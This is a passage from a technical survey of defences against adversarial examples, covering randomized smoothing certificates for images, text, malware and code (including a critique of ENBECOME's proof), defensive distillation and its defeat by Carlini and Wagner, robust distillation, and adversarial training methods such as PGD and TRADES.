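Suppose f labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of x "cat", and an attacker then moves x by δ, which moves all the copies by δ too. The defender knows nothing else about f, so the proof uses the worst case: of all classifiers that label 90 per cent of the original copies "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" votes when the copies move.

That worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along δ, the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 90 per cent of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from x. If the attacker moves x by 0.5 towards it, the classifier still labels 61 per cent of the copies "cat". The majority disappears only when x reaches the boundary.

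Every other classifier with the same 90 per cent vote keeps at least as many votes as the flat one, so the guarantee holds whatever f is. It is also the best possible guarantee from pA and pB alone, because the flat classifier changes its label just beyond 0.64.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound on pA. They set pB to one minus that bound. Each certificate had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, whereas a correct deterministic proof has no such chance of error.

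The certified radius depends heavily on the number of copies. If 90 out of 100 are classified as "cat", the lower bound on pA is only about 0.775, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.38. With 9,000 out of 10,000, it is 0.61. Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, because the next copy might have been classified differently. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is 0.75, and 100,000 copies raise it only to 1.9.

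Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 photographs at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Getting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

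Some methods avoid most of the noisy runs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate how the noise would spread the logits, then draw samples from the approximation. On small devices this was up to 494 times faster. They say the formal guarantee still holds, but their confidence bound covers only sampling error. The approximation treats most of the network as linear near the input, and if it overstates pA, the certified radius could be too large.

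### Removing the noise before the vote

The theorem holds for any f, but the certificate is useless if f can't classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. They chose the diffusion step whose noise level matched σ and removed all the noise in one pass, which is faster than many small steps and accumulates less error. Their method uses the same kind of model as DiffPure but adds voting and a theorem that guarantees robustness, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

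A denoiser that estimates the noise wrongly can leave some of it in the image or add false detail. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that produced especially confusing denoised images, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples, and trained the classifier on those images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

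| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 68 (76) | 74 (79) |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 59 (76) | 64 (79) |
| 2.0 | 19 (57) | 39 (67) | 40 (68) |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 22 (67) | 29 (68) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so their figures could be off by about nine points, and the small differences between the last two columns mean little. The gain over the 2019 results is real, but the denoiser accounts for only part of it, because Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and the newer methods use BEiT, a much stronger vision transformer.

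The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10, where the methods share one architecture. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' method certified 43 per cent of images, and a diffusion denoiser with an unmodified classifier certified 45.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised this to 57.0 per cent, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' training raised it to 62.8 per cent. On small images, most of the improvement came from adapting the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. An older method, which uses no denoiser and trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, did slightly better at this radius, with 63.4 per cent.

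### What the radius means for pixel budgets

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change every value in an image by up to ε. If the image has d values, the change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least ε√d to cover every such attack.

For CIFAR-10, covering ε = 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43, so the 62.8 per cent certified at 0.5 also holds at 2/255. That is close to the 66 per cent that deterministic verification reached at the same budget. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. Even the radius of 3.0 in the table covers only about 2/255.

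More noise can't easily close this gap. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels partly average it out, but at σ = 1 their ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy had already fallen to 44 per cent.

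### Hiding pixels and words

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words or program tokens. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the general principle that a guarantee needs only a measure of the distance between the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked inputs. If the two inputs often produce the same copies, f must often give their copies the same label.

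Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied this by hiding most of an image. Each copy keeps k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a special "no information" value. If the attacker has changed r pixels, a copy keeps at least one of them with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. In all other cases the original and attacked images give identical copies, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ. The label is safe if pA − Δ is above one half.

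An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 and the attacker changes 8, Δ is 0.38, so pA must be above 0.88. At this setting, Levine and Feizi labelled about 97 per cent of digits correctly and certified more than half of them against any change to 8 pixels.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which does the same with words. In a test on news items reported in *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 40 per cent of the words gave 96.2 per cent accuracy and a median certificate of one changed word. Hiding 90 per cent lowered accuracy to 91.1 per cent but raised the median certificate to five words. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the method to systems that rank documents. An earlier method, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), votes over random synonym substitutions instead, so its certificate covers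 only synonyms that the defender has listed.

RanMASK's certificates slightly overstate robustness. Zeng and colleagues subtract β·Δ instead of Δ, where β is the probability that f returns the label on copies that keep at least one changed word. This would be valid if they knew β for the words the attacker chooses. They estimate β by averaging over random choices of words, find it close to pA, and use pA instead. But an attacker can choose the words f relies on most. For a 40-word text with four words kept and pA = 0.9, Levine and Feizi's rule certifies four changed words, while RanMASK's certifies five.

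### Deleting bytes

Masking keeps the length of a text fixed, so the certificate no longer holds if an attacker inserts even one word. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solves this by deleting elements instead of masking them. It makes many copies of a program file, deleting each byte with probability q, and takes a vote over a malware classifier's predictions on the copies.

If the attacker has replaced r bytes, a copy loses all of them with probability qʳ. What is left could equally have come from the original file. The vote for the correct label can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ, and the certificate holds if

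pA − 1 + qʳ > 0.5.

The same bound covers deleted and inserted bytes, since an inserted byte also disappears if the copy omits it. With q = 0.995, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 edits.

In the main test, the unprotected classifier labelled 98.9 per cent of files correctly. Deleting 99.5 per cent of the bytes lowered this to 96.5 per cent. The median radius was then 137 bytes, and 91 per cent of files were both correct and certified at 128 bytes. Deleting 99.9 per cent raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7 per cent. Deletion reduced accuracy more on a second collection of files, where deleting 99 per cent of the bytes was enough to lower it from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent.

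Real attacks on malware detectors often make changes well beyond the largest radius that RS-Del can certify. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, adapting the gradient-based ones to the vote, and four of them far exceeded that limit. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the unprotected classifier.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) later extended the certificate to more than two classes in *CERT-ED*, their method for text. On spam messages averaging 228 words, it reached 97.8 per cent accuracy with a median radius of six words.

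Source code is harder to certify, partly because functions are short. Judging by the median radii, a typical malware file has about 250,000 bytes, so deleting 99.5 per cent still leaves more than 1,000. To certify against an attacker who inserts 20 tokens of dead code into a 200-token function, the defender must delete at least 96.6 per cent of the tokens, which leaves about seven.

Renaming a variable also takes many edits when the certificate is measured in tokens. In the FFmpeg function av_fft_init, the variable s appears six times, so renaming it takes six edits. At a deletion rate of 90 per cent, no vote can certify robustness to more than six edits.

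### ENBECOME: a vote over edited names

Han and colleagues' defence, ENBECOME, avoids this problem by counting identifiers instead of tokens. They present it as the first certified defence for neural code models. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

1. For each copy, it selects 90 per cent of the program's identifiers at random.
2. It edits each selected name by inserting, replacing or deleting random characters, and makes the same change wherever the name occurs. For instance, env might become enQv, enQ or nv. Longer names get more edits.
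3. It classifies 100 such copies and returns the most common label.

With CodeBERT as the classifier, ENBECOME reduced the average attack success rate from 42.43 to 9.74 per cent in defect detection and from 21.51 to 1.33 per cent in clone detection. The averages cover the renaming attacks MHM and ALERT and the restructuring attack CODA. In defect detection, the average rates for RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model, were 21.77 and 27.29 per cent respectively. ENBECOME took 0.72 seconds per function, compared with about 0.01 seconds for RoPGen and SPACE.

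It had little effect on accuracy. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 0.29 per cent, but its results table shows a rise of 0.29 points, from 61.86 to 62.15 per cent. In a separate test on 1,000 functions, accuracy fell from 64.3 to 62.9 per cent.

Other models stayed more vulnerable. The share of programs on which ALERT succeeded fell from 79 to 25 per cent with GraphCodeBERT and from 87 to 30 per cent with StarCoder, a larger code model. However, StarCoder's accuracy was only about 50 per cent to begin with, no better than guessing between two labels.

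### Does the certificate hold?

Han and colleagues report a mean certified radius of 1.63 identifiers in defect detection, where functions have an average of 6.55 identifiers. Their theorem closely follows RanMASK's, with identifiers in place of words. The proof uses the fact that if a copy keeps none of the names the attacker changed, the original and attacked programs give identical copies.

That is not true here, because ENBECOME edits the characters of the other names instead of replacing them with one fixed mask, so the results still depend on the original names. The attack on av_fft_init renamed nbits to mp3. A random edit might turn nbits into nbts and mp3 into mp3k, but one edit to each can never produce the same name. With one edit per name, the two programs therefore have no noisy copies in common, and the overlap that the proof needs is zero.

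A made-up classifier shows that the theorem fails. Suppose f labels a function clean if any variable name has more than ten characters, and defective otherwise. A defective function has ten variables, all with names of at most eight characters. ENBECOME edits nine names in each copy, by one character each, and f labels all 100 copies defective. ENBECOME's formula then certifies the function against any four renamings. But if the attacker renames one variable to CPUArchState, which has 12 characters, the name still has at least 11 after one edit, so f labels every copy clean. If ENBECOME makes more edits per name, the attacker can pick a longer name.

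Real classifiers don't work like this one, and ENBECOME may well stop most attacks that rename one or two variables. But the theorem is supposed to hold for every classifier, so the radius of 1.63 is not a proven bound.

The paper also defines its random set of identifiers inconsistently. In the description of the method, the set contains the names to edit, but in the proof it contains the names to keep. Only the second definition can produce the reported radii. If a copy keeps one name in ten, the set has a 10 per cent chance of including the one name an attacker has changed. If the set were the nine edited names, the chance would be 90 per cent, and the formula could not certify even one renaming.

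Correcting the masking would leave two smaller problems. The proof multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent, which inflates the radius much as RanMASK's shortcut does. The reported radius is also one too high, because the algorithm, as described, raises r one step at a time until the theorem's condition fails and then returns that failing value. A program with a reported radius of 2 would therefore be safe against only one renaming.

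One could easily design a sound version by replacing each selected name with a fixed mask, or with a random name chosen independently of the old one, and using Levine and Feizi's rule. CodeDenoise comes close to the second option. Tian and colleagues based its first stage on randomised smoothing and draw whole new names from a vocabulary, but they use the vote only to spot likely mistakes and don't derive a certificate from it.

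Even a sound version might not be worth using. For a function with six identifiers, if each copy keeps one name, a unanimous vote certifies at most two renamings. Canonical renaming covers any number of renamings with a single run of the classifier. The vote would be preferable only if seeing one original name per copy improved accuracy considerably. ENBECOME's accuracy figures can't show whether it would, because its edited names remain partly readable.

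### Attacks that know about the vote

Even a corrected certificate covers only renaming, not rewritten loops, dead code or other edits. ENBECOME did reduce the success rate of CODA, an attack that also restructures code, from 44.39 to 11.70 per cent in defect detection. This result is experimental and depends on how thoroughly the attack searched for adversarial examples.

Han and colleagues describe no attack designed to beat the vote. They found that most edited copies of an adversarial program get the correct label again. As with CodeDenoise, this is to be expected when attacks stop as soon as the undefended classifier changes its label.

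An adaptive attacker would use expectation over transformation, which averages the classifier's probabilities over many edited copies of each candidate program. Counting only the winning labels would guide the attack poorly, because a better name may not change any of the 100 votes. Zeng and colleagues found that majority voting can mislead greedy attacks on text, so a low success rate for an ordinary greedy attack is weak evidence of robustness.

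The extra time is modest. At 0.72 seconds per vote, the roughly 2,000 queries that ALERT needs per program would take about 24 minutes.

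## Defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second, and deploys only the second. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot et al., 2015) reported that this cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 96 per cent to below 1 per cent. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner raised the rate back to 96 per cent by slightly changing the attack.

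### Learning from probabilities

Ordinary distillation makes networks smaller. A large network, the teacher, labels the training data with its probabilities, and a small network, the student, learns to reproduce them. The label "seven" identifies only the digit in an image, but if the teacher assigns 60 per cent to "seven" and 40 per cent to "one", the student also learns that this seven looks rather like a one.

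Teachers are often so confident that the other probabilities are close to zero, which leaves the student little to learn from. A softmax with a temperature T spreads them out:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. With logits of 8, 4 and 0, the ordinary setting T = 1 gives 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 per cent, while T = 4 gives 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label doesn't either.

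*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends training the student on a mixture of these soft labels and the true ones. It multiplies the soft-label part of the loss by T², because the gradients from soft labels shrink in proportion to 1/T².

### Distillation as a defence

Papernot and colleagues kept the second network the same size as the first because they wanted robustness rather than compression. Their procedure has four steps.

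1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, using a softmax with a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, again at that temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

Papernot et al. reasoned that attackers follow gradients, so a network with smaller gradients should be harder to attack. They showed that, for fixed logits, the derivative of each output probability with respect to each pixel contains a factor of 1/T, where T is the softmax temperature. The deployed network runs at T = 1, but they expected the lower sensitivity from training at a high temperature to persist in its weights. They described this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

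They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixel values, 112 at most. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts in total. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Training | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
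| Distilled, T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

Yuan and colleagues misreport these results in their survey, writing that distillation reduced JSMA's success rate "by 0.5% and 5%". The rate fell *to* about those levels, a drop of 95 percentage points on digits and 83 on CIFAR-10. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) repeats the mistake, which makes the defence look useless even against JSMA, the attack it did stop.

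### Why the gradients vanished

The second network has to match its soft labels while the softmax divides its logits by T. Suppose that T is 20 and the label gives two classes 90 and 10 per cent. The ratio of the probabilities is 9, so the gap between the logits must be

20 · ln 9 ≈ 43.9.

At T = 1, nothing divides that gap any more. The second class now gets a probability of about exp(−43.9), or 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

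In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the top class then rounds to exactly 1, so the cross-entropy loss is zero and stays zero after a small change to a pixel. A program may still compute a gradient of around 10⁻¹⁹ through the second class. At T = 100, the same 90/10 label requires a logit gap of 220, and that gradient also rounds to zero.

This is gradient masking, and it removes no errors. Changing the temperature never changes which logit is largest, so the network has the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 20.

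The argument about the factor of 1/T fails because training makes the logits grow roughly in proportion to T, which cancels the benefit. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth on digits in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

This suggests a different reading of several of the original results. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier. They also reported that an attacker had to change 14.08 per cent of a digit's pixels on average, up from 1.55 per cent. But JSMA could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3 per cent of a digit, so the higher average probably reflects mainly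 that limit.

Soft labels alone gave very little protection. Distillation at T = 1 left the attack's success rate at 91 per cent on digits. In another test, Papernot and colleagues trained a network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small value for each other class, and the attack still succeeded 86 per cent of the time. They concluded that the defence needs the information about similar classes in a teacher's probabilities. A simpler explanation is that neither of these networks had inflated logits.

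### How Carlini and Wagner removed the effect

Their first attack was a modified JSMA. Before computing gradients, they divided the distilled network's logits by T, which brought the probabilities back to a usable range. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At T = 100, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit for 96.4 per cent of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed 45 pixels. This doesn't show that distillation weakens a network, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

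Their second attack avoids the softmax by comparing logits directly in its loss, so large logits can't make the gradient vanish. Carlini and Wagner report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it succeeded on every image under all three measures of the change's size. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

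| Measure | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They describe the benefit of distillation as almost nothing. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80 per cent, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.023 is still only six of the 255 brightness steps. Across digit networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed.

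A third attack needed no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial digits on an ordinary network and required the wrong class to lead by a margin of at least κ. When κ reached 40, all of the digits also fooled the distilled network. A margin of about 20 was enough against a second ordinary network.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stops the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, but they could not explain why. Its failure matters little for security, since stronger attacks succeed every time.

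The original authors soon accepted that attackers could evade the defence. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a variant with an extra class for outliers.

### Distilling from a robust teacher

Robust distillation has a similar name but a different purpose. It aims to make a small network robust by training it to imitate a large one that already is. The large network usually gets its robustness from adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) distinguishes the two methods and attributes the apparent success of defensive distillation to gradient masking.

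The student learns from the teacher on both clean and adversarial inputs, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A common version, RSLAD, uses the loss

(1 − α) · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x)) + α · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x + δ)).

Here t and s are the probabilities from the teacher and the student, and α sets the balance between the two terms. KL(P ‖ Q), the sum of Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ) over the classes, measures how far Q is from P and is zero only when they are equal. At each training step, an attack like PGD searches for the change δ within the budget that makes the second term largest.

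Suppose the teacher's output for a clean image is 80 per cent "cat" and 20 per cent "dog". If the student's output for the clean image is the same, the first term is zero. If the attack changes the student's output to 40 and 60 per cent, the second KL is 0.8 · ln 2 + 0.2 · ln(1/3), or about 0.33, and training pushes the student back towards 80 and 20. The student is trained to match the teacher's output for the *clean* image even when it sees the attacked one, so it doesn't copy mistakes that the teacher makes under attack.

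Smaller students keep less of the teacher's robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) used a teacher with 46 million parameters. Students with 11, 5 and 1 million parameters, trained with one of the methods it compares, had robust accuracies of 51.8, 48.8 and 44.3 per cent under the most damaging of four attacks. Even the smallest student was therefore far more robust than an ordinary network.

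A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares four CIFAR-10 teachers in detail. It classes the most robust, with 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, as a bad teacher and the least robust, with 56.94 per cent, as a good one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) likewise found both effective and ineffective teachers when it distilled robust networks into a ResNet-18 by six methods. A defender therefore can't just pick the top network from a leaderboard as the teacher, and has to test the student's robustness.

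Newer methods search for better training examples. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) creates one set of examples to fool the student and another that suits the teacher. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the methods it compares on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Distillation can also be part of certified training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a CIFAR-10 teacher had 72.41 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 but almost no certified accuracy. Its student had 68.39 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08 per cent certified accuracy, but clean accuracy fell from 88.67 to 79.21 per cent. At 8/255, the student lost almost 20 points of clean accuracy.

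### Why softened labels would not protect code

There seems to be no published test of defensive distillation on a source-code classifier. The nearest evidence is a test on text classifiers, which found little or no change in robustness, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022).

There is little reason to expect defensive distillation to work better on code. Attacks such as ALERT and MHM use only the classifier's output, so vanishing gradients don't hinder them. A function with six identifiers and 10,000 candidate names for each has 60,000 possible single renamings, and an attacker who can run the classifier a thousand times per second can try them all in a minute. If one of them changes which logit is largest, the label changes at any temperature.

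Distillation might still make such attacks look weaker. Greedy search relies on changes in the classifier's confidence, but a classifier distilled at T = 100 may output a confidence of exactly 1 for nearly every candidate. An attacker could get around this by using the logits if they are available, trying names until the label changes, or transferring adversarial programs found on an ordinary CodeBERT. A fall in ALERT's success rate alone would therefore be poor evidence that the defence works.

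Soft labels also contain less information in defect detection than in digit recognition. With two classes, "defective" and "not defective", they show only how sure the teacher is, while with ten digits they also show which wrong classes an image resembles.

### Compressed code models under attack

Developers distil code models to make them smaller rather than to defend them. A distillation method called Compressor reduces CodeBERT from 476 MB to 3 MB. In *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) compared distillation with pruning, which removes the least important weights, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They attacked three code models and their compressed versions with ALERT, MHM and two other renaming attacks.

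Accuracy on unmodified programs hardly changed. In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT and all three compressed versions scored 98 per cent. Under attack, the compressed models were usually weaker than the originals. The distilled ones did worst and never beat the original. But distillation also compressed the model far more. It made CodeBERT about 160 times smaller, while pruning removed at most 45 per cent of its weights, so the extra weakness may come from the student's small size rather than from distillation itself.

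The same team examined distillation more closely in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025). They tested students made by two methods, AVATAR and MORPH, which both train on the teacher's softened probabilities. The table gives attack success rates in per cent with CodeBERT as the teacher. The WIR-Random attack replaces the most influential names with random ones.

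| Task and attack | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, ALERT | 16.9 | 48.6 | 33.2 |
| Clone detection, MHM | 32.2 | 61.9 | 44.3 |
| Clone detection, WIR-Random | 29.3 | 56.8 | 30.9 |
| Clone detection, CODA | 30.6 | 66.9 | 50.9 |
| Vulnerability prediction, ALERT | 59.3 | 90.6 | 64.8 |
| Vulnerability prediction, MHM | 64.1 | 90.8 | 79.9 |
| Vulnerability prediction, WIR-Random | 42.2 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
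| Vulnerability prediction, CODA | 78.9 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

The students' clean accuracy was within four percentage points of the teacher's, so ordinary testing would have missed most of this. With GraphCodeBERT as the teacher, the gaps were generally smaller, and in a few cases a student was harder to attack than its teacher.

These students are the closest thing to a test of softened labels on code, and in most cases they were easier to fool. But they were much smaller than their teachers, so they don't test defensive distillation itself.

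*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that models compressed by quantisation could be more robust to altered prompts than the originals, although these models generate code instead of classifying it.

MORPH attempts robust distillation for code. *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* introduced it after finding that compressed models were far more likely than the originals to misjudge code clones after small edits, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms. MORPH searches for a student design that is accurate, small, fast and stable under such edits. According to *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), MORPH measures stability by counting how often an edit changes the student's prediction.

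In the table, MORPH's CodeBERT students resisted every attack better than AVATAR's, which suggests that this helps. But in vulnerability prediction, MORPH's GraphCodeBERT students did worse than AVATAR's under all three renaming attacks. One likely reason is that MORPH prepares its students for edits chosen in advance, whereas an attacker searches for the edits that do the most harm.

Another weakness is that MORPH trains the student on the teacher's outputs for edited programs and assumes that those outputs are correct. In vulnerability prediction, however, ALERT fooled the CodeBERT teacher on 59 per cent of the programs that the teacher had classified correctly. A simple correction, based on RSLAD's loss, could be to train the student to match the teacher's output for the original program on every edited version, so that it wouldn't inherit the teacher's mistakes on the edits.

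## Adversarial training of image classifiers

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Most of the robustness that survived the re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020 came from this method, and nearly every network near the top of RobustBench uses it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

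minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

E is the average over labelled images. Mądry and colleagues proposed using PGD for the inner maximum, which gives a simple loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, typically one or two thousand.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget, then run PGD against the current network. Ten steps of 2/255 are common at a budget of 8/255.
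3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new attacks each time because the network has changed.

If PGD found the exact maximum, and only one δ reached it, the gradient at the attacked image would be the gradient of the worst-case loss. In practice PGD finds an approximate maximum, so the weight update is approximate too.

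For a linear classifier, the worst attack is known exactly, and its effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier cat example, it raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.75. Training can reduce this increase by making the sum smaller, which favours a few strongly informative values over thousands of weak ones.

The attacks make training slow. An ordinary weight update takes about as much computing as three runs of the network, and each PGD step adds two more. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a common version with ten PGD steps at 27 runs per update, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

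### Why one-step training can collapse

Replacing PGD with a single fast gradient sign step saves time and works at small budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one-step training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave 74.72 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 76.14 per cent of the best method it compares. At 12/255 the same training left no robustness. The table gives the results for four one-step methods at that budget, in per cent.

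| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fast gradient sign step | 80.23 | 0.00 |
| The same, from a random starting point | 61.65 | 0.00 |
| The same, with stronger noise first | 62.56 | 30.17 |
| A step based on a different norm, without noise | 71.12 | 32.13 |

Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The usual explanation is that the network learns to mask its own gradients. A one-step attack jumps straight to the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway along the jump, and drops back to 0.1 at the end. Training uses only the loss at the end, so it doesn't correct the high loss halfway. PGD takes shorter steps and finds that high loss.

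A smaller perturbation budget leaves less room for the loss to curve in this way. A random starting point varies where the jump lands, but it did not prevent the collapse at 12/255. The collapse is easy to miss because clean accuracy stays high and the network still resists the attack used in training. A defender can detect it by regularly running PGD on held-out images.

### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may mislabel the image even without the attack, or it may label the original correctly while a wrong label lies within the attacker's reach. The total robust error is the sum of the two:

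robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues based their 2019 method, TRADES, on this split between clean error and boundary error. Their network has 84.92 per cent clean accuracy and 53.08 per cent robust accuracy on RobustBench, so its clean error is 15.08 per cent and its boundary error is 31.84 per cent.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

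L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's predicted probabilities from those it gives the clean image, so the attack doesn't use the true label. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the predictions stable.

Suppose one network assigns the correct class a probability of 80 per cent on a clean image and 50 per cent under attack, with the rest going to one other class. Its two loss terms are 0.22 and 0.19. A less confident network assigns 60 and 55 per cent, and its terms are 0.51 and 0.005. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total loss, at 0.42 against 0.52. With β = 5, the second does, at 0.54 against 1.19. A high β can therefore make a network less confident on clean images.

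Raising β doesn't always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31 per cent with β = 3 and fell to 70.69 per cent at β = 6. Earlier researchers had found 5 to be the best value for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that most of this work uses. The gradient masking that Talluri reports for TRADES also depends partly on β.

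### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail more slowly, through robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice and colleagues described in 2020. Researchers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at fixed points in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a ResNet-18 is trained with ten-step PGD, its robust accuracy on test images peaks straight after the first cut, then falls significantly as training continues. The loss on the training images keeps falling and clean test accuracy holds steady, so ordinary monitoring does not reveal the drop.

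Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this happens with strong attacks and doesn't depend on masked gradients. The likely cause is a shortage of data. The network has to give the right label everywhere in a box around each training image, which is much harder than labelling the image alone. With only 50,000 images, it can eventually fit those boxes without learning anything that helps on new images.

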